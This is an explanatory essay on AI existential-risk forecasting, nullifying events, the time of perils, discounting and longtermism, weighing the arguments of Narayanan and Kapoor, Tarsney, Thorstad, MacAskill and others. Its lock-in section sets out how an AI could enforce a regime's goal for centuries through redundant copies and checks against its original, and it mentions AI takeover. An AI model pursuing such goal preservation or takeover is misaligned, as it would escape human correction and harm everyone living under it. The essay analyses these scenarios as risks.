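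Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. There is no such class for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes, but we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

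Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the risk using thousands of records of small impacts and a tested physical theory that connects an impact's size to its frequency and effects. Nobody has an equivalent theory for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

The only remaining evidence is the forecaster's own record, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that no record could show skill at estimating such a rare event. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. If both forecast ordinary events of every likelihood, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the second is worse using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

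This last point is weaker than it looks, because those huge numbers come from a test made up mostly of events that aren't rare. If we gave the second forecaster only rare events, such as 300 unrelated disasters that each had a one-in-a-million chance, she would give each a 1% chance and expect about three to happen. By her estimates, the chance of none happening would be less than 5%, yet almost certainly none would. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore catch a habit of exaggerating small risks. The real difficulty is that an AI takeover has no reference class, so even more scoring couldn't show that someone who is good at estimating the chance of volcanic eruptions or coups is also good at estimating the chance of a takeover.

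Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's intuition that the risk is 3% is not enough. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would certainly burden many people because of a speculative danger.

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safety law would cost $20 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe whose harm the government values at $100 trillion. The law pays for itself if the risk is above 0.2%, since 0.1 × 0.2% × $100 trillion is $20 billion. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the law as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if it never states a probability.

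The reply is correct, but it shows only that the government must judge whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. The median estimates from the 2022 tournament were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Either estimate would justify this law, so the eightfold difference between them wouldn't matter. The 2023 sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would not justify it. If the law cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on whether the government relied on the superforecasters or the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in such cases, because there is no good evidence about which forecasters to choose.

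Their objection doesn't justify assuming that the risk is low. A reader points out in a comment below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or, as the essay also says, likely to make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but set aside the reasons they might understate it because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That view is defensible, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

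They also wrote that anyone who did trust these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The results of questions resolved since then don't support that preference, and the results on AI progress favor the AI experts.

The two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can, in principle, assign probabilities to unique events, and they approve of forecasting measurable milestones such as changes in the labour market. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which is one way to make decisions without agreed probabilities.

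### Belief and plausibility

Another response is to keep the numbers but ask for more than one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it.

Lohn's example is a die with three of its six faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports an outcome. Only one face definitely has a star, so the belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. Plausibility is the share that remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two faces definitely have no star, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. That answer leaves out the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which measures ignorance.

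For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn gets a probability from these by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two. Here are two imaginary experts:

| | Certain it will happen (belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
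| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, about the same as the initial gap between the two groups in the 2023 study. They agree exactly on how much evidence there is for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against it. If real experts turned out to be like this, the useful research would be into reasons to think AI is safe. Nobody has asked real experts, and Lohn suspects that the two groups in 2023 differed in belief as well.

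The method also has problems. The worried expert's 25% comes from very little evidence and depends on how one treats the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, another common choice, would give about 50%. Plausibility is also high for any disaster that nobody has evidence against, so a plausibility of 99.85% may sound alarming although it reflects only the expert's ignorance.

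Combining experts' estimates is even harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate represents ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each adds evidence for it and neither has evidence against it. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for handling the conflict.

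Lohn acknowledges this, and says that experts' beliefs may be no more accurate than their probabilities. The practical recommendation is that officials keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and then ask how strong the evidence is on each side. A panel could add both questions to its next survey with very little extra work.

### AI forecasters

Teams of good human forecasters are slow and expensive, which is one reason records are so short. AI systems can now do much of this work. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the 0.26-point gap could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

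The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from the institute's own test. Its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. There is also some doubt about what the test measures. Some of its questions come from prediction sites, and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. A system could therefore do very well by copying it. Good Judgment Inc's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions supposedly about judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered from data tables. (The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest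 in the outcome.)

Even with those doubts, forecasts that take little effort to produce would help with long-range work. A ministry could rerun a risk model with hundreds of inputs every week, or ask for the chance of an attack under each of fifty policies. But those are conditional questions, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems about a year earlier. Even a good answer may not show cause and effect, just as the 2026 panel's forecasts did not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk.

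The institute is trying to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which gives them the repeated runs of history that Tetlock's study lacked. Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to real governments.

Both human and machine forecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but it solved one in September.

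None of this is evidence about long horizons. Metaculus's examples of typical questions are how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A bot that answers these well has shown only that it can forecast a few months ahead. Waiting won't necessarily produce a longer record, because developers replace their models so often. By the time anyone can score a ten-year forecast made in 2026, the system that made it will be long out of date, and its successors will have no ten-year record.

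## Estimating how long an action's effects last

Suppose a government prevents an AI catastrophe in 2035. People in 3035 benefit only if the difference this makes lasts a thousand years. A second catastrophe in 2100 could destroy everything the government saved. Or, if the 2035 catastrophe had happened, its survivors might have rebuilt by 2300, and people in 3035 would have lived much the same lives anyway.

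In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls both kinds of cancellation "nullifying events" and builds a model around how often they happen.

### From a yearly rate to a duration

The model has three main quantities. The first, p, is how much the action raises the probability that the world is in the better state. The second, v, is how much better that state is in each year that it lasts. The third, r, is the yearly rate of nullifying events. If r is constant, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so the expected benefit in year t is p × v × e^(−rt). If v is constant too, adding up all future years gives:

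**p × ∫ v e^(−rt) dt = p × v/r**

A successful action is therefore worth 1/r years of the better state.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Total value of success | Chance that the difference survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years' worth | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years' worth | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years' worth | 90% |

Both kinds of cancellation count toward r. Suppose campaigners persuade a country to pass an AI safety law. Parliament has a 2% chance of repealing it each year, and without the campaign, a similar law would have had a 3% chance of passing each year. This makes r 5% a year, so the campaign gains about 20 years' worth of the law, even though the law would last 50 years on average. Tarsney expects reforms of institutions and values to fade faster than reductions in extinction risk, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the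 first attempt fails.

If humans went extinct, other civilisations might eventually replace ours. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth, provided most other mammals survived. If no species did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction could be worth about 75% less than it seems. But evolution would probably take many millions of years to replace us, so this hardly affects how much preventing extinction would benefit people in 3035.

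The same reasoning complicates estimates of the harm from AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so the very long-run harm depends on how much worse that civilisation would be than a human one.

### What $1 million could buy

Tarsney applies the model to a charity with $1 million to spend. If it spends the money on public health in poor countries, it can expect to save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. It could instead pay for research that makes human extinction slightly less likely.

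To estimate p for the research, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to doing so. The charity's $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He deliberately chose a very low figure to test whether the case for the research would still hold.

If humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size, civilisation produces about 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Multiplying by p gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 healthy years per year. This benefit would have to last more than 80 million years for the research to match the public health programme, which requires r to be below about 0.000000012 a year. Few people would expect a civilisation on one planet to be that stable. The threshold is much easier to meet if $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion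 and the future holds a hundred times as much value each year. On those more generous assumptions, r only has to be below about 0.6% a year.

The result also changes if people settle space. Tarsney assumes they set out in 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people living around the average star. The volume they reach grows with the cube of time, so v grows too. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer can make the research ten thousand times more valuable. On these assumptions, the research is more valuable than public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. At one event every 100,000 years, it is about 33,000 times as valuable, and nearly all the benefit arrives within the first million years.

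Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over the possibilities. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives r a one-in-a-thousand chance of being no higher than one in a million a year. Those two small probabilities are enough to make the research 47 times as valuable as public health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround the stars with computers running vast numbers of happy simulated minds raises the ratio to about 160 billion.

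He warns that the case for the research may then depend on tiny probabilities, perhaps one in 10¹⁸ or less, of enormous benefits. Many people think a sensible decision-maker should ignore probabilities that small. The probabilities are also hard to defend. One reviewer of the paper would have put some of them as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry criticised an earlier version of the paper in 2022, arguing that its treatment of uncertainty favours the research because of what it assumes about the value of settling space. The published calculation includes a small chance of a wonderful future in space and assumes that less wonderful futures there are worth at least zero on average. An equal chance of suffering as bad as that wonderful future is good would cancel the gain.

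They also object that the model starts counting nullifying events only a thousand years from now, after an action's effects have had plenty of time to fade. In principle, p accounts for any cancellation before then. But Tarsney guessed p from a share of the world's labour, without estimating how often nullifying events would happen in those first thousand years. If they happened at a rate of 1% a year, only about one difference in 22,000 would last until the year 3022.

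Friedman and colleagues point out that the research could be worth funding for the benefit to people already alive alone. If seven billion people each have 40 years left to live, extinction would take 280 billion years of life from them. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that implies $1 million could lower extinction risk by one in ten million. If extinction would otherwise have come soon, that saves an expected 28,000 years of life among people already alive, nearly three times as many as public health would. How long the effects last matters to the charity's choice only if p is much smaller than one in ten million.

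### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between becoming able to destroy themselves and learning to control that ability. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in such a period, so existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if we survive. Thornley notes in *Summary* that this is compatible with Tarsney's constant rate, which applies only after the first thousand years.

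Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year for 50 years, then 0.01% a year forever. Humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving the first 50 years, and if it does, it can expect to last another 10,000 years. Its expected survival time is about 39 years from the first period plus 0.61 × 10,000 years from the second, or about 6,100 years in total. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the expected survival time is 100 years.

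Most of the difference disappears if the danger lasts too long:

| Years of risk at 1% a year | Expected years if risk falls to 0.1% | If it falls to 0.01% | If it falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 650 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| 200 | 220 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 500 | 110 | 170 | 770 |

The hypothesis also changes the value of acting now. Removing this year's 1% risk gains about one expected year if the risk will always be 1%, and about 61 if the risk will fall to 0.01% after 50 years.

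### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that very high existential risk makes prevention less important unless the risk later falls. People who believe the risk is that high usually draw the opposite conclusion.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk. If the risk is 20% a century and humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so it is worth 0.1 × 5, or half a century. If the risk is only 2%, survival is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by just one point, which is worth 0.01 × 50, also half a century. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same whatever the level of risk, but reducing it by one percentage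 point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

The gap between high-risk and low-risk estimates widens if later centuries are more valuable. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. When risk is high, an action that also lowers future risk is still not worth much more. With a risk of 20% and no growth in value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever is worth only five-ninths of a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to effects that last for different lengths of time.

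A time of perils can restore the high value of prevention, but only if it is short. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, the person should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and it might be better to enjoy the time they have.

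He doubts that the danger will end soon. If technology created the present risk, further technology could easily add to it, so someone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why. He considers three explanations:

- People might become wiser and cooperate more. Thorstad replies that uniting the world would make a country with 5% of its population value prevention at most twenty times as much, which he thinks is far too little to produce the necessary fall.
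- Rich societies might spend more on safety because further consumption adds little to their lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this eventually drives the risk towards zero. But the model assumes that countries spend optimally, although each has a reason to leave the cost of safety to others. It also treats consumption as the source of the risk, when most pessimists worry about new technology.
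- People might spread to other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts total existential risk this century at one in six, attributes only one in 10,000 to natural causes. A hostile AI that could take over Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

One reply is that even an unlikely fall in risk can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to the 50-year time of perils in the earlier example, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 1% a year. The expected future grows from 100 years to only about 160. But if the later risk would be one in a million a year instead of one in 10,000, the same 1% chance raises the expected future to about 6,200 years. Thorstad accepts that small probabilities matter but answers that the kind of fall matters too. In the second case, about 98% of the expected years come from a scenario to which the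 forecaster gives a 1% chance. He adds that doubt about the fall could lower estimates of the value of prevention by three to ten orders of magnitude. Other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, could then more easily overturn them.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that extinction risk could be low even if it never changes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, suggested that this was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500. A known risk of 0.018% a year would give the same expected future, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. This is a good reply to someone who is unsure of the risk, but it doesn't help someone who is confident that it will stay at 20% a century.

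Thorstad's argument therefore seems correct about that person. It does not settle whether the risk will fall, and it is not a reason to reject precautions that are justified by their benefits to people alive today. Thorstad says it is too large a question for the paper whether advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage every other risk. Whether AI could do this depends on whether it can keep any arrangement in place for centuries.

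### How AI could make a state last

Dictatorships have always ended, partly because dictators die, their heirs want different things, soldiers change sides and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. MacAskill's essay for Forethought summarises how this could happen. For example, a president in 2045 whose country dominates the world militarily might want the same constitution enforced for ever.

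The president's engineers train an AI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. This step is weak because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal. If the engineers get the goal slightly wrong, the AI could preserve something the president never wanted.

The AI is given the power to enforce the goal, either by running the country or by settling disputes for police and military robots that obey the constitution. The robots also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones. The weakest assumption is that one group can get this much power. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortal AI systems could keep competing with one another. He thinks the only route to world domination that might work is for a single AI to improve so fast that it overtakes everyone else combined,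 and he doubts this will happen.

In a later essay, MacAskill answers that lock-in doesn't require a single world power. One country could lock in its own constitution and keep a stable share of global power, or two countries could sign a treaty that their AI systems enforce. But each treaty partner would have to verify the goals of the other's systems, which would take a far better understanding of what happens inside an AI than researchers have now.

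To preserve the goal, the regime stores copies of the AI in many places. Suppose it has ten data centres, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction every year, and replaces any that it loses. The chance of losing all ten in one year is one in ten billion. But the failures may not be independent. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a design flaw ruins every copy at once, the goal will last about 1,000 years on average, however many copies there are. Hanson points out that ordinary software can also be copied forever, yet people keep changing it and it stops working properly as its surroundings change.

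An AI that runs a country for centuries has to learn, and learning could change its goals. The regime therefore reloads the original AI from time to time to inspect the current version. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The weakest point is the original's competence, because an AI from 2045 might not understand one from 2500 well enough to notice that its goals had changed.

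Future technology could also remove other sources of change. The president could live indefinitely or leave a digital copy in charge. Later generations could be designed to approve of the regime, so it would hardly need to watch them. Eventually there might be no important technology left to invent, and defence might become so strong that outsiders could not interfere. All of this depends on technologies that don't exist, and the regime would have to survive until it had them. Hanson adds that even a world government would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would be too late to help anyone living under it in 3035.

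If each of these five parts had an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and any one failure ended the arrangement, it would last about 200 years on average. Lasting a million years would require a total failure rate of about one in a million a year. Lock-in for a few centuries is therefore much more plausible than permanent lock-in, and it would still be a disaster for the people born under it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century, concedes in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his discussion of societies stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel.

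MacAskill is more confident that some effects will last. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it depends heavily on untested technology, as the steps above show.

An AI that could enforce a constitution for a thousand years could probably also enforce a ban on engineered viruses. This way of lowering existential risk, which Thorstad sets aside, could therefore create the lock-in that others fear if the people or systems in control have bad aims.

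A nullifying event can also undo the benefit of stopping a seizure of power. If a country defeats one attempt in 2035, but there is a 1% chance every year afterwards that another succeeds and becomes permanent, the first victory gains an average of 100 years of freedom. To gain an average of 1,000 years, later generations would have to keep the yearly chance down to 0.1%.

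## Deciding how much future people count

To decide how much to spend on a long-term effect, a government needs to know how much it values future benefits, as well as how long the effect lasts. Suppose a safety programme would prevent an AI disaster that would otherwise do $100 billion of damage in 2226. Whether the programme is worth $1 billion today depends on how much the government values a benefit 200 years away.

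### Discounting

Economists usually weigh benefits to future people using a discount rate, a yearly percentage that makes a future benefit count for less than the same benefit today. At a rate of d, a benefit t years away keeps 1/(1 + d)^t of its value.

| Discount rate | Value kept after 200 years | Most worth paying now to prevent $100 billion of damage in 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | $82 billion |
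| 2% | 1.9% | $1.9 billion |
| 5% | 0.006% | $5.8 million |

The programme is a bargain at 0.1%, worth its cost at 2% and a waste of money at 5%. Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

**discount rate = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality × growth in consumption)**

The part in brackets accounts for the expectation that later people will be richer. Aversion to inequality measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. If it is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. Growth of 2% a year would make people 52 times richer in 200 years. With an aversion of 1, a dollar would then do 1/52 as much good, which is the 1.9% in the table. If an AI disaster made consumption shrink by 1% a year instead, a dollar in 2226 would do about seven times as much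 good as one today. This part of the formula applies only to money and what it buys. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) point out in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that joy and sadness do not matter less when people are richer.

The first term often combines pure time preference with the risk that no one will be alive to benefit. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* treats pure time preference as only one component of the term, and Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2002) lists "changing life chances" separately. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, there is an 82% chance that anyone will be alive in 200 years to use a dam built today, which is a good reason to discount the dam's benefits. But a government deciding whether to prevent extinction can't treat the 0.1% as fixed, because the policy is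 meant to change it.

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later. Greaves and colleagues reject it with an example in which someone can either spare a single victim from being tortured in ten years' time or spare two victims in a century's time. They think saving the two is clearly the right choice. Any rate of pure time preference above about 0.77% a year would favour saving the one.

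Defenders of giving less weight to future people's welfare argue that people are impatient about their own lives, and that perhaps a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. But someone who takes a smaller pleasure today over a larger one next year bears the loss themselves, while people born in 2200 have no say in how much their welfare counts.

Another defence of discounting is that people are entitled to favour those close to them, as parents favour their children. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that some versions of this are plausible, but doubt that they justify enough discounting to matter. This defence also fits badly with a constant discount rate. At 1% a year, a person living in 2326 counts for about a third as much as one living in 2226, although both are complete strangers to us.

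The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that a zero rate of pure time preference would demand too much of the present generation. An undiscounted gain of one dollar a year forever would outweigh any single sacrifice. The growth part of the formula reduces this problem when later people are richer. Someone could also limit what morality demands of one generation without claiming that pain in 2226 is less bad than pain today. The case against pure time preference therefore seems stronger, at least where the benefit is preventing suffering or death.

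Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers support a zero rate of pure time preference. Economists are more divided: in a survey they cite, 38% of specialists in discounting supported a zero rate. Yet Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for an overall discount rate of 2%, which most economists also back. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. These findings are compatible, because a pure time preference of zero, an aversion to inequality of 1 and growth of 2% give a discount rate of 2%. But it would be a mistake to take that 2% from a climate model and apply it to deaths. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, concludes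 that over such long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations behind it. That is a reason to estimate directly how rich future people will be and whether they will exist.

### Whom extinction would harm

People who reject pure time preference can still disagree about whether it matters that future people exist. This question belongs to population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people.

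Suppose an AI system could kill all eight billion people alive in 2040, who would lose half a good life each on average. If it doesn't, another 100 billion people will live over the next thousand years. Of these, 95 billion will have good lives and 5 billion will have lives so miserable that it would have been better for them never to be born. Let a good life count as +1 and a miserable one as −1.

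| View | Present lives cut short | Good lives that never begin | Miserable lives avoided | Net loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 4 billion | 95 billion | −5 billion | 94 billion |
| Person-affecting view | 4 billion | Not counted | Not counted | 4 billion |
| Person-affecting view that counts miserable lives | 4 billion | Not counted | −5 billion | −1 billion |
| Suffering-focused view, misery weighted 20 times | 4 billion | 95 billion | −100 billion | −1 billion |

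The total view adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist miss nothing. Extinction would still be a disaster on this view because it would kill billions of people early, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out. Some people who hold the view also think that creating a miserable person is bad, even though creating a happy one isn't good. This makes the last figure in their row negative.

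Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Whether extinction counts as a net loss depends on how much more. With misery weighted ten times as heavily as happiness instead of twenty, extinction would be a net loss of 49 billion.

A negative figure does not make killing people permissible. Most people who hold these views also think murder is wrong regardless of its effect on the total. An AI that replaced humanity might also create far more suffering than people would have.

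Each view has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. The total view implies that a population of ten trillion people with lives worth 0.01 each is better than one of ten billion with lives worth 1 each, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the simple person-affecting view, nothing would be lost if everyone alive happily agreed to have no children. On a suffering-focused view, an empty planet can be better than one where almost everyone flourishes.

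The harm from lock-in is less controversial. If 100 billion people will live either way, with lives worth 0.9 each in free societies or 0.2 each under a permanent dictatorship, the dictatorship lowers the total value of their lives by 70 billion. This loss counts even if creating happy people has no value. Greaves and MacAskill use this point to argue that the case for influencing AI does not depend on the total view.

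### Today's choices change who is born

Laws change who is born, because they affect when people meet, move and start families, and a couple who conceives a month later will have a different child. A law that delayed advanced AI would lead to an almost entirely different population within a few generations.

Suppose a parliament rejects an AI safety law in 2030, and a dictatorship takes permanent control in 2060. A woman born in 2100 has a hard life under it, but one worth living. If the law had passed, her parents would never have met and she would not have existed, so she can't say that the parliament made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes it as an obstacle to saying that future people have claims on us based on their well-being.

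On a narrow person-affecting view, then, the dictatorship harms hardly anyone born long after 2030 unless their lives are worse than never existing. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. They prefer a "wide" view, which matches each person in one outcome with someone in the other. It would match the woman's life at 0.2 with someone else's at 0.9, making the dictatorship 0.7 worse for that pair. They also point out that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people whose identities depend on climate policy. If that dependence removed our reasons to prevent the damage, governments would have little duty to the unborn to limit warming.

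Another answer is that a regime can violate the rights of someone who is glad to be alive. The non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom the parliament's vote harmed, but it is not a good reason to be indifferent between the two futures.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism in terms of the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or choose a career. In those decisions, they say, the best options overall are close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefits come more than about a century from now. The argument runs as follows:

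1. The future could contain an enormous number of people. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives a century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of lives is 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.
2. A person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives, and more good lives make the future better.
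3. Some actions change which lasting state the world ends up in. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a green, which stays put once it falls into a hole. Extinction is one such hole, and rule by an AI with fixed goals could be another.
4. Even a slight change in the chance of such a state therefore has a larger expected benefit than anything that helps only people in the next century.
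5. When so much is at stake and the personal cost is fairly small, people have a duty to choose one of the best options.

For the fourth step, Greaves and MacAskill compare several uses of $100 with buying bed nets against malaria. They use three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest is also 10¹⁴, but it comes from assuming that humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species. The higher ones allow for people settling space or for conscious digital minds.

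| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved if the future holds 10¹⁴ | If it holds 10¹⁸ | If it holds 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁴, only spending on AI saves more lives per dollar than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the risk by one in 100,000 and save an expected one billion lives. They admit that no hard evidence supports these numbers, but the $1 billion would match bed nets even if it lowered the risk by only one in 400 million.

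The first two steps matter just as much. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, it must be only about seven in a billion for humanity to have a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. If the yearly risk stays at 0.1%, humanity can expect another thousand years and 100 billion lives, and AI safety beats bed nets by a factor of 4 instead of 4,000. The estimate of 10¹⁴ lives therefore depends mainly on the risk falling almost to zero, which Thorstad doubts will happen.

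Greaves and MacAskill also call a zero rate of pure time preference nearly essential to their argument. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future with ten billion lives a century is worth only about ten billion present lives, and $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves 0.01 of a life. Raising the assumed chance of an AI catastrophe to 1% would make this spending more effective than bed nets again, but 63% of the benefit would then come within the next century, so the far future would no longer account for most of it.

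The argument also assumes that people can tell which actions help in the long run, but some philosophers think we are clueless about this.

### Whether humanity would recover from a smaller disaster

Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because survivors could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden accept his ethics but question whether the population would recover.

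One way to score a disaster is to divide the share of all present and future lives that would be lost by the share of present lives that would be lost. Extinction scores 1. A disaster from which the population recovers scores less than 1, because most later generations would be as large as before.

Economists have several models of how many children people would have after a disaster that killed many people. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, can afford more children and eventually replace the people who died. If social norms determine family size, families stay the same size and the population remains smaller. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the pleasure of having children against the cost, including lost wages. A shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent on children costs more. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, a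 disaster that kills more than about 13% of people but leaves buildings and machines intact reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage.

Suppose instead that a nuclear war started by AI kills half the population and destroys half the machines, buildings and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and the number of children per family don't change. The population stays 50% smaller forever, and the war scores 1, the same as extinction. Alexandrie and Eden infer that preventing the war would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction, assuming that governments already divide their prevention budgets in the best way for people alive now.

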